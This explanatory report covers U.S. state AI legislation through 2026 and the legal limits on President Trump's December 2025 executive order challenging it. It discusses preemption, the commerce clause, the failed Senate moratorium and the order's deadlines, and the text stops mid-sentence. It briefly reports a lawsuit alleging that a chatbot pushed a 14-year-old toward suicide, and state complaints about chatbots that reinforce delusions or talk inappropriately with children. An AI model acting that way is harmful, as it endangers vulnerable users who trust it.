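# State AI laws after Trump's order against them, 2025 to 2026

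## How states and Washington share power over AI

The United States has no general federal law on artificial intelligence (AI). States have written their own laws, on subjects from hiring software to election videos, and a company that sells an AI product nationwide has to follow all of those that apply to it. Opponents call these differing rules a "patchwork". On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" ("the order"), which told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to look for grant money they could deny to states that keep them. The New York Times reported in spring 2026 that states of both parties were still passing AI laws. How far a president can stop them depends mostly on constitutional law, though it also matters that most state legislatures meet for only a few months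 of the year.

### What counts as federal law

States can regulate new technologies such as AI without Washington's permission, because they have a general power to govern for the health, safety and welfare of their residents, called the police power. The main limit on this power is the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the U.S. Constitution. It makes the Constitution, federal laws and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land", and state judges must follow them even when state law conflicts with them. When federal law displaces state law, it is called preemption.

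Federal law that can override state law includes statutes passed by Congress and some agency rules. In *City of New York v. FCC* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court read the Constitution's Supremacy Clause to cover regulations that an agency properly adopts under authority from a statute. In 1986, the Court had ruled against the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had tried to make state regulators use its accounting methods for depreciation when they set prices for in-state telephone service. Congress had withheld that power from the FCC, and the Court held that an agency may preempt state law only within the scope of the authority Congress has delegated to it.

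Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), a treaty becomes binding domestic law only if Congress passes a statute to implement it or the treaty conveys that it should take effect without one.

### Why an executive order cannot void a state statute

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to officials who work under him. No statute gives presidents a general power to issue such orders, though everyone accepts that they have it. As Richards explains in *Executive Orders* (2021), a guide from the research arm of Congress, an order has legal force only if it rests on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on power Congress has delegated to him. A later president can generally revoke it.

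In *Medellín*, a president tried to override state law without Congress behind him. The International Court of Justice had found that the United States failed to inform 51 Mexican nationals of their rights under a treaty on consular help, and that they were entitled to have their convictions reviewed. President George W. Bush then declared in a memorandum that state courts would give effect to that judgment. José Medellín, on death row in Texas, relied on the memorandum to ask for a new hearing. The Texas court turned him down because state law limits repeat petitions of this kind.

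The Supreme Court sided with Texas. It called President Bush's interests "plainly compelling" but held that his memorandum was not federal law that could displace the state's rule. The justices used Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 scale, under which presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's expressed or implied will. Bush's memorandum was in the weakest category because the treaties he relied on needed a statute to take effect at home, and Congress had not passed one. Bush lost even though he was acting in foreign affairs, where presidents usually have more freedom to act than they do in regulating domestic business.

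Bush used a memorandum and Trump an executive order, but Richards finds no clear legal difference between such forms. More importantly, Trump's order is narrower than Bush's memorandum. Its text (Federal Register, 2025) instructs federal officials but not state courts or legislatures, and it is to be implemented "consistent with applicable law". Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that the order neither preempts any state AI law nor purports to. Companies still had to obey the same state laws after Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025.

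Sehgal (2026), in *POTUS Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for Vermont's legislators by one of their own lawyers, wrote that an executive order cannot directly preempt a state law but a federal regulation can. The Supreme Court has drawn the same distinction. Bullock notes that an agency's policy statement generally cannot preempt state law by itself, although a party in a lawsuit may cite it.

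### Express, field and conflict preemption

When a federal law exists, courts still have to decide how much state law it displaces. They look for what Congress intended, mainly in the words of the statute. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) sorts the Supreme Court's cases into a few types.

In express preemption, the plainest kind, Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate some subject. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars state laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier", and the Supreme Court relied on that clause to stop a state from enforcing guidelines on airfare advertising. How much state law a statute displaces depends heavily on its wording, and "related to" is broad. A railroad safety statute is narrower because it displaces state rules only where a federal rule is "covering" the same subject. In one case under that statute,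 the Court allowed a claim over inadequate warning devices at a crossing but blocked a claim over the train's speed.

Under field preemption, courts infer that Congress left no room for state laws on a subject, even though it didn't expressly bar them, because federal regulation is so thorough or the federal interest is so dominant. The standard example is the registration of foreign nationals. In 1941 the Supreme Court set aside a Pennsylvania law that required them to register with the state and carry a state identification card, because Congress already had a complete registration system. Field preemption invalidates state laws even when they agree with federal law.

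Conflict preemption blocks a state law when nobody could obey both it and a federal law, or when obeying both is possible but the state law gets in the way of what Congress wanted. The Court illustrated the first kind with a federal law against selling avocados with more than 7% oil and a state law against selling them with less than 8%. In a case of the second kind, the Court blocked a state-law claim that a car without a driver's airbag was negligently designed, because federal safety rules had let manufacturers choose among several kinds of passive restraint.

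Congress can also limit how much state law it overrides by including a savings clause, which lists the state laws that a federal law leaves in place. The federal hazardous waste statute has one that lets states impose stricter requirements than the federal ones. This is called floor preemption because the federal rule is a minimum that displaces weaker state rules but not stricter ones. Congress cannot give orders directly to state governments. Adkins and colleagues point out that a preemption clause has to work by giving rights to private parties or placing restrictions on them, even if it is worded as a command to the states. An airline, for example, gains a federal right to set fares free of state interference.

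Courts sometimes favor the states by applying a "presumption against preemption," under which they read a federal law as leaving the states' traditional powers intact unless Congress clearly intended otherwise. The Supreme Court has applied this presumption unevenly, and since 2016 most federal appeals courts to consider the question have dropped it where a statute has an express preemption clause.

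All of these doctrines require some federal law, and there is little on AI. Bullock pointed out in December 2025 that companies facing heavy costs under a state law can bring a preemption suit themselves, without waiting for the Justice Department, and that he knew of none that had done so against the best-known state AI laws. This suggests that their lawyers had not found a strong claim under existing federal regulations, though companies also hold back from lawsuits for other reasons.

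### Interstate commerce and federal money

Federal courts can strike down a state law that violates the Constitution, even without a federal statute. Free speech and equal protection are possible grounds, but Trump's order stresses interstate commerce most. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred from it that states may not discriminate against that commerce or unduly burden it, even when Congress has done nothing. Courts call this limit the dormant commerce clause.

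A state that put burdens on out-of-state AI developers and exempted its own would probably lose in court. Few if any of the laws at issue do this, and a Cornell scholar quoted in Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025) thought the core of the administration's argument requires such discrimination. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a case about an Arizona rule that cantaloupes grown in the state be packed there, a law that treats everyone alike fails only if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The Supreme Court made that harder to show in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected a challenge to a California animal welfare law with large effects on pork production in other states.

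An older line of cases helps the administration more. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*, a federal trial court struck down a New York law on adult material online because publishers at the time could not tell which readers were in New York and would have had to change what they showed the whole country. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a 2026 blog essay, argues that this reasoning no longer applies, since companies can now locate their users and switch features on or off by state. That seems right for a law requiring a chatbot to display a notice, but less clearly so for a rule about how a developer tests a model before release, because the developer has one model and cannot test it differently for each state. Even then, a challenger would have to show that the rule's burden clearly outweighs its benefit.

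Congress can also influence states by attaching conditions to the grants it gives them. The conditions must be clear enough for a state to know what it is accepting, and they must relate to the program's purpose. *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations Over State AI Laws*, a law firm's note on Mondaq, explains that they also must not be so coercive that the state has no real choice. A federal agency can add a condition only if Congress has authorized it. The Department of Transportation, for example, had required states to help enforce immigration law in return for transportation grants. A federal court in Rhode Island ruled against the department in November 2025, partly because the statutes behind the grants did not authorize that requirement.

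### What the state laws cover

State legislators introduced 589 bills on private-sector AI in 2025, with at least one in every state, according to a count that Botero and Zweifel-Keegan cite in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*. The resulting laws fall into a few categories.

Frontier-model laws apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, which statutes usually define by the computing power used in training. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It addresses very large harms, such as an incident that kills more than fifty people or causes over a billion dollars in damage.

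A second group of laws covers automated decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. One example is Colorado's 2026 law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Addicting Info's October 2026 explainer *Who gets to regulate AI?*, the law's main duties include telling people when an automated system helps decide something important about them. People who receive an adverse decision can also ask for a human to review it where that is commercially reasonable.

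States are most active in legislating on chatbots. Early in 2026, legislators in 30 states were considering more than 60 chatbot bills, and California, Maine, New Hampshire, New York and Utah had already passed chatbot laws in 2025. The new bills most commonly require a chatbot to disclose that it is not human. Many add stricter rules for children or for companion chatbots, which companies build to maintain a personal relationship with a user.

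Deepfakes are AI-generated images, audio or video that imitate real people. Dozens of states either require labels on AI-made political ads or ban deceptive deepfakes close to an election. A federal court has blocked parts of Montana's law on free speech grounds. Such challenges can defeat state AI laws regardless of Trump's order.

States also regulate their own use of AI. Connecticut's Public Act 23-16 (2023), for instance, requires the state to publish an inventory of the AI systems its agencies use. Trump's order partly exempts such laws, telling his advisers not to propose that Congress preempt state laws on government purchasing and use of AI.

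The usual categories of state AI law overlap and leave some subjects out. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan describe a Vermont bill that combines rules for large models with rules for automated decisions. They think the use of personal data to set individual prices, which is outside those categories, may be the fastest-growing subject. New York already requires companies to tell customers when they set prices this way.

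### When states make law

A state bill follows much the same path as a bill in Congress. A legislator introduces it, a committee studies and often rewrites it, and the full chamber votes. The other chamber then repeats the process, except in Nebraska, which has only one. Once both chambers have passed the same text, the governor can sign or veto it. The legislature can override a veto with enough votes. Most bills fail by running out of time. MultiState's *2027 Legislative Session Dates*, a guide for lobbyists, tracks the last day to introduce a bill, the "crossover" date by which it must leave its first chamber, and whether an unfinished bill carries over to the next year.

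Legislative sessions are short because most state legislators work part-time and have other jobs. The American Dental Education Association's *State Legislatures Overview* puts the typical session at two to six months. State constitutions and statutes set the starting date and sometimes the length. Alabama allows 30 working days within 105 calendar days, according to Ballotpedia's *Dates of 2026 state legislative sessions*.

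The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) keeps the national calendar, and the August edition of NCSL's *2026 Legislative Session Calendar* (2026) shows how early the year ends. Four states, Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas, had no regular session in 2026 at all. Most of the other 46 began in January:

| Regular sessions in 2026 | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Ended by April 30 | 21 |
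| Ended in May or June | 15 |
| Scheduled to end after June 30 (North Carolina, California, Pennsylvania) | 3 |
| Meeting throughout the year | 7 |

By the end of June, 36 of the 46 legislatures had finished their sessions. A threat from Washington in May came too late to change a vote in 21 of them, unless lawmakers returned for a special session, and the special sessions on NCSL's list dealt with matters such as congressional maps, taxes and budgets. Governors can still sign or veto bills for some weeks after legislators go home.

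Several of the states that matter most for AI are exceptions. California's session ran to August 31, so its governor's last decisions come in September, and New York, Illinois and Massachusetts are among the seven states whose legislatures meet all year.

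## Early state laws and the failed moratorium in Congress, 2023 to November 2025

Many state legislatures appointed commissions and committees to hear from experts on AI before turning to binding rules. The number of AI bills rose from fewer than 200 in 2023 to 1,208 in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026). In Texas, witnesses told a select committee that unchecked AI systems could expose private data, perpetuate bias or make wrong decisions about consumers. The Texas Legislature cited that testimony in its summary of the AI bill it passed in 2025. When Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill, Texas became the fourth state with an AI law that covers many industries, after California, Colorado and Utah, according to *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, a report from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

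### The Texas act

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) bases a company's liability on its intent. It prohibits building or using an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. Worse results for a protected group do not by themselves prove intent to discriminate. Only the state attorney general can sue, and he must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. A company that does not fix it owes $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that a court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for each that the court considers incurable. A company has a defense if someone else misused its system, if it found the violation through its own testing, or if it found the violation in an internal review while largely following a recognized risk framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of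 Standards and Technology (NIST). The act also creates a testing program, known as a regulatory sandbox, that lets approved companies try out AI systems for up to 36 months without the usual state licenses, though the act's prohibitions still apply.

The Texas act probably affects far fewer systems than Colorado's 2024 act would have, because it requires intent, which is hard to prove, and few companies set out to discriminate. Schmidt notes in *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws* that Colorado's act required "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The lighter approach helped the Texas act pass in a Republican state, by 31 to 0 in the Senate and 121 to 17 in the final House vote.

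Abbott signed the act on June 22, 2025, while Congress was considering a ban on enforcing such laws. In a message attached to the act, he wrote that he was signing because nobody yet knew what federal law would require. He added that if Congress did ban enforcement, he would tell state agencies to do what was necessary to keep Texas's federal funding.

### The House text

The ban that worried Abbott began in May 2025, when Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's large tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The full provision appears in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI legislation. States could still have passed AI laws, but for ten years the provision would have barred state and local governments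 from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce.

The definitions were broad. An "automated decision system" included any process based on statistical modeling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. Much ordinary software does that, including software most people wouldn't call AI.

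The provision exempted laws that carry criminal penalties. It also exempted laws that met three tests: their main purpose was to make AI easier to deploy, they put no substantive requirements on AI that comparable technology did not also face, and any fees they charged were reasonable. The drafters joined these tests with "and", so under a literal reading, a general consumer protection law would have met them only if its main purpose was to make AI easier to deploy. A court might have avoided that result by holding that a general law does not "regulate" AI.

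The House offered no federal rules to replace the state ones. The rest of the section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems with commercial AI. The House passed the whole bill 215 to 214 on May 22, after late changes that included the exemption for criminal laws, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

### The Senate ties the ban to broadband money

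Republicans were moving the bill through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. The Senate's Byrd rule bars such bills from including provisions that have no effect on the budget or only an incidental one. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that a plain ban on state laws would probably violate that rule.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. His committee's text of June 5 added $500 million for AI infrastructure to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal program that pays for internet access. Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) reported that states would have to pause their AI regulations to be eligible. On June 25 the committee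 released a revised version that called the moratorium a "temporary pause" and satisfied the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules.

Senators then argued about how much money was at stake. Cruz's committee described the pause as voluntary. In a press release quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*, it said that states that took none of the new $500 million would not have to follow the conditions. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's top Democrat, thought the whole program was at risk. In her memo *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, she pointed out that the funding ban applied to money under "this section", which she took to mean the entire BEAD statute. The federal government had already promised the states their shares, but the states had not yet committed the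 money to internet providers. On her reading, they could not do so until they certified that they had stopped enforcing their AI laws. Utah, which requires businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with generative AI, would have had $317 million frozen.

Cantwell was leading the opposition, but the drafters' later changes suggest that her objection had some merit. The last version, published as the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, applied the funding ban only to the new $500 million. But if a state took some of that money and then broke the pause, federal officials could take back "grant funds awarded" to it. The text did not limit this to the new money, so a state would have risked a large broadband grant to get a share of a much smaller one.

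### Who objected

Many of the objections came from Trump's own party. On June 27, seventeen Republican governors (2025) wrote to the leaders of the House and Senate, praising the bill as a whole but asking them to remove the moratorium. They said it would undo protections that states had already passed, including an Arkansas ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's disclosure law. They warned that people would go without such protections for ten years while waiting for federal rules that nobody had written. They also complained that Congress was "burying" so large a change in a budget bill without public debate.

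Republican state legislators made similar points. Doug Fiefia, a Utah representative who had worked at Google for five years, called a decade "a lifetime in technology", according to Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*. More than 260 state legislators and many state attorneys general also protested, according to Quinlan (2025) in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Local officials also objected in a June 26 letter, which NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers, published on behalf of states, cities and counties.

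Child-safety groups warned that the moratorium would leave companies accountable to nobody. Parents whose children had died after online harms also wrote to lawmakers. One of these parents, Megan Garcia of Florida, has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She called the moratorium "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Associated Press).

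The moratorium was the top priority of major technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

### The 99 to 1 vote

On the last weekend of June, Cruz negotiated a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Blackburn wanted to protect children online and to save her state's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of an artist's voice. The new version cut the pause from ten years to five. It also exempted generally applicable laws on subjects such as child online safety, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's name, image or voice.

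The exemption let a state enforce those laws against AI only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on it. The Senate text did not define that phrase, so a company facing a child-safety suit could have argued that the burden on its product was undue. The state would then have had to defend its law and possibly its broadband money. Critics objected to this wording in particular.

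On Monday, June 30, Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell on an amendment to remove the whole provision. In a statement quoted in Tech Policy Press' *US Senate drops proposed moratorium on state AI laws in budget vote*, she said the measure "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She said Congress should not block state protections until it had passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy. Cruz complained that "outside interests" had opposed the deal and said Trump had called it "a terrific agreement".

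The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the larger bill, cast the only vote against removing it. The bill Trump signed on July 4 did not limit state AI laws.

Fewer senators opposed the moratorium than voted to remove it. Cruz voted to remove his own provision after the deal failed. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and fought the moratorium, said it had looked as if it might survive only hours earlier. Some senators probably saw no point in defending unpopular language that was about to lose. Still, the vote shows that supporters could not keep the Senate's Republican majority united, even after halving the length of the ban and exempting the most popular laws.

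### The defense bill and the leaked order

The administration returned to the idea within weeks. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan proposed withholding broadband funding from states whose AI laws the administration found too burdensome.

In November, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that Republican leaders were trying to put a ban on enforcing state AI laws into the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes that defense bill every year, and members often attach unrelated measures to it. Trump backed the effort in a November 18 post on his social network, Truth Social. He called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes," either in the defense bill or in a separate one, and warned that China would otherwise catch up.

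Reporters also obtained a draft executive order that month. According to Quinlan, the draft would create a task force to sue states over their AI laws and would restrict funding for states with "onerous" ones. The White House was thus preparing the order while still asking Congress to act.

The opposition from the summer formed again. On November 25, a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general asked congressional leaders to reject any moratorium, according to *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025), a release from their national association, NAAG. The next day, Matsui (2025), a Democratic representative from California, and colleagues sent a letter opposing both the defense-bill language and the proposed order. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the language "a poison pill". The attempt to pass a moratorium failed in early December, days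 before Trump signed the order, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

### The case for one national rule

Companies and their allies talk most about the cost of complying with many different laws. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Cruz it was hard to imagine how his company would comply with "50 different sets of regulation". Meta told the White House in April 2025 that state rules would raise compliance costs. The National Association of Manufacturers warned of a patchwork that "could stifle innovation", in endorsements the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*.

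Good evidence for the size of these costs is lacking. Altman and the manufacturers gave no figure in those statements, and all three speakers represent businesses that would have to pay. Their statements make it believable only that differing laws cost something. A useful estimate would separate the cost of differences between states from the cost of regulation itself, since a strict federal law would also be expensive to follow. Researchers would also need to disclose who funded their work, because both companies and their critics have a stake in the result.

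Altman's reference to fifty sets of rules was also a prediction, since only four states had broad AI laws in mid-2025. States can reduce the differences by accepting the same technical standards, as Texas does by giving a defense to companies that follow NIST's framework. But states are not required to do this, and the number of bills was growing every year, so companies had reason to expect more conflicting rules.

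Start-ups may have a better complaint than large companies, which can spread their legal costs over many more customers. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, urged Trump to restrict state regulation. Some state laws, such as California's SB 53, mostly spare small firms, but laws on how businesses use AI can cover them too. The Texas act applies to anyone who does business in the state, whatever their size, although its 60-day period to fix violations and its testing program should help small firms.

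Another worry is that a few large states will make the rules for everyone. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025) that "AI doesn't understand state borders" and that Washington should therefore set the rules for interstate commerce. A developer with one national product may find it cheapest to follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere. California is the state most likely to set that standard, since it has passed more AI laws than any other state since 2016 and is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

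This worry conflicts with the complaint about costs. If a company follows California's rule everywhere, the patchwork costs it less because it mostly has one set of rules to learn, but people in other states then live under a rule they had no vote on. The governors of Wyoming, South Dakota and Alabama all signed the letter against the moratorium. They may still dislike California's influence, and have opposed the moratorium because it would have taken away their own states' powers too.

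Supporters also say that state rules could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. The Republican governors accepted that the competition was serious but wrote that the country "should not sacrifice the health, safety, and prosperity of its people" for it. An endorsement that Cruz's committee published in June 2025 said that the United States was winning the global AI race. States had enacted 99 AI laws in 2024 alone, so those laws had evidently not ended the country's lead. This is weaker evidence about the effect of stricter laws, and neither California's SB 53 nor the Texas act was yet in force.

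Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, wrote for WLF, a free-market legal foundation, in June 2026 that Anthropic wanted any federal override of state AI laws "construed narrowly", with doubtful cases decided in the states' favor. Jung himself wanted Congress to act, because lawsuits can challenge only one state law at a time.

### The case for state authority

Defenders of state laws first point to Congress's failure to legislate. During the July debate, Blackburn said it was frustrating that Congress had been unable to pass laws on online privacy or deepfakes, while the states had. Exceptions include a bipartisan bill of May 2025 with stricter penalties for distributing intimate images without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. But the moratorium would have removed state rules without putting federal ones in their place.

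This argument is strong against the 2025 moratorium but weaker against a federal law with real protections. Cantwell, who led the effort to remove the moratorium, said afterward that the vote would let senators work together on a national framework. State laws may even help produce one, because companies that face many state rules have a reason to accept federal regulation in exchange for relief from those rules. The moratorium would have given companies that relief before they accepted any federal regulation.

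States can also try different approaches and learn from one another. Dan Knodl, a Republican legislator from Wisconsin, said that Congress should not "put handcuffs on the laboratories that the states are". Texas and Colorado are a natural comparison because Texas chose to punish bad intent, while Colorado chose to require care. The comparison is only useful if somebody measures the results. The Texas act requires yearly reports on its testing program and a study of the state's AI regulation, but it excuses state agencies from new duties that the legislature does not fund. It is also hard to attribute effects to one state's law when a company sells the same product in both states.

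The Texas act overrides every local rule on the use of AI systems, so the state's legislators did not extend the argument to their own cities. This suggests that they also see value in uniform rules when they write the rules themselves.

In their November letter, the attorneys general listed AI scams, chatbots that reinforce delusions, and chatbots that have inappropriate conversations with children, and warned that a moratorium could keep states from responding quickly to new dangers, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). Five states passed chatbot laws in 2025, while Congress was still debating whether to let states regulate AI.

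Supporters of the moratorium answered that states already have laws against fraud and unsafe products. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* said that the pause would not affect "tech-neutral laws, such as those for consumer protection". Prosecutors could still have acted against an AI scam. These general laws would have helped less with problems specific to AI, such as a child mistaking a companion chatbot for a friend, where a state may want to require a disclosure or a safety feature before anyone is hurt.

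States can also be slow. Texas has no regular legislative session in 2026, so unless the governor calls a special session, legislators cannot correct a mistake in the act until 2027, a year after it took effect.

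## The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed the order in the Oval Office on December 11, 2025, with Senator Cruz and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick beside him. The day before, the House had passed the defense bill without a ban on state AI laws, The Spokesman-Review reported. Trump said at the signing that either the United States or China would win the AI race, and that if companies needed approvals from fifty states, one "hostile actor" could stop them. Sacks, his AI adviser, said more than 100 state AI bills had already passed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States* (2025).

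### Trump's complaints about state laws

The order's opening section, as printed in the Federal Register, lists three objections to state AI laws: fifty different sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups; states increasingly require companies to build "ideological bias" into their models; and some state laws regulate business outside the state's borders.

Trump's only example is Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination, which he says may force AI models to give false results so that outcomes do not differ between protected groups. Bullock thinks the act is a bad law but found nothing in it that requires an untruthful output. It covers only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact, and it requires companies to take reasonable care and keep a great many records. A nervous company might still adjust a model's scores to be safe, which is perhaps what Trump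 meant by "may". The act remained a federal target even after Colorado repealed it, when the administration named it in a July 2026 proposal (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

The leaked November draft had also attacked California's SB 53 and dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as speculation. Trump's staff removed both passages. Bullock thought this lowered the chance that the administration would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

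Section 2 makes it US policy to keep the country's dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework". Trump says Congress should help create that framework, and that until it exists his administration must curb the "most onerous and excessive" state laws.

### The assignments and their deadlines

The rest of the order hands out work to federal officials.

| Section | Who must act | Task | Deadline |
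|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Set up the AI Litigation Task Force | January 10, 2026 (30 days) |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish an evaluation that names "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 (90 days) |
| 5(a) | Commerce Department | Issue a notice on who can get leftover BEAD money | March 11, 2026 (90 days) |
| 5(b) | All agencies | Review whether they can attach AI conditions to discretionary grants | None |
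| 6 | Chairman of the FCC | Open a proceeding on a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce names the laws |
| 7 | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Issue a policy statement on AI and deceptive practices | March 11, 2026 (90 days) |
| 8 | Sacks and Kratsios | Recommend a federal law to Congress | None |

The task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the policy in section 2. It can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment. It consults four White House advisers on which laws to challenge.

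The order does not define "onerous". The Commerce Department must at least name laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. It can also name any other law it thinks conflicts with the policy, and it may point out state laws that promote innovation.

Other parts of the order depend on this list. A state can lose BEAD money under section 5(a) only if one of its laws is on the list, and the FCC's 90-day period does not start until Commerce publishes the list. If Commerce had published it on the last permitted day, the FCC would have had until June 9, 2026. The task force does not have to wait for the list.

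Section 5(a) largely determines what the Commerce Department's BEAD notice will conclude. The notice must make states with listed laws ineligible for non-deployment funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". It must also describe how differing state AI rules threaten broadband construction.

Section 5(b) is looser but could affect far more money. Bullock estimates that state and local governments receive about a trillion dollars a year in federal grants. More than a quarter of that is in discretionary grants, where agencies have more say over who gets the money. Agencies must determine whether they may make these grants conditional on states not passing conflicting AI laws. A state that already has such a law could sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while it receives the grant. Section 5(a) doesn't mention such an agreement, so a state on the list might have to repeal or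 amend its law to get its BEAD money back.

The FCC only has to consider "whether" to adopt a disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FTC, however, must issue a statement explaining when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs, which implies that some of these laws are already preempted. Many lawyers doubt that either agency has the power to preempt state laws in this way.

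### What the exemptions protect

Section 8(b) bars Sacks and Kratsios from asking Congress to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, computing and data center infrastructure, the state's own purchasing and use of AI, and "other topics as shall be determined". On data centers, their recommendation may still propose permitting reforms that apply generally.

These exemptions apply only to the recommendation to Congress. If a state bars companion chatbots from sexual conversations with children, for example, Sacks and Kratsios cannot propose that Congress override that law. But the Attorney General may still sue to block it, and Commerce may still call it onerous, in which case the state may then lose grant money. The state could not go to court to enforce section 8(b), because section 9 says that the order gives nobody enforceable rights.

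Some conservative commentators replied that agencies would leave child safety laws alone anyway. Bullock agreed that the exemption reflects the administration's preferences to some extent, but he pointed out that "child safety" is a vague category. States could rewrite many of the laws the White House most dislikes to concern children, and the administration would then have to choose between honoring its exemption and pursuing its policy. The administration did oppose a state law on sexual images. In August 2026 the Justice Department backed a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" technology, as Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported.

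### Suing the states

The policy in section 2 of the order is not federal law, just as Bush's memorandum was not in *Medellín*, so a judge cannot strike down a state law for being more than "minimally burdensome". Trump more or less concedes this in the order, because he gives the lack of a national standard as his reason for acting now. As Harvard Law Review puts it, authority to bring lawsuits is no substitute for authority to make law. The task force can use the policy to choose which states to sue, but it needs a separate legal ground for each lawsuit.

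Sacks suggested that the federal government could override state AI laws under its authority to regulate interstate commerce, according to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026). But the Constitution gives that authority to Congress. John Bergmayer of the technology policy nonprofit Public Knowledge answered that states regulate interstate commerce "all the time". Without a statute, and with few federal AI regulations, the administration mostly has to rely on the dormant commerce clause, so it must address the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

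California voters had banned the sale in their state of pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small to lie down or turn around in, or from those pigs' offspring, wherever the farm was. California imports almost all its pork, so farmers elsewhere would pay most of the cost. Two farm groups sued. They admitted that the law treated farmers inside and outside California alike, but argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states.

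All nine justices rejected that rule. The majority observed that almost every state law has effects outside the state, and that the older cases the farmers cited were about protectionism. In one of them, New York had kept out cheaper milk by forbidding out-of-state dairy farmers to sell below the state's minimum price. The ruling defeats the simplest version of Trump's complaint about laws that reach across state borders.

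The farm groups also asked the Court to weigh the law's burdens against its benefits under *Pike*, the cantaloupe case. They lost that argument 5 to 4, but the five justices in the majority had different reasons:

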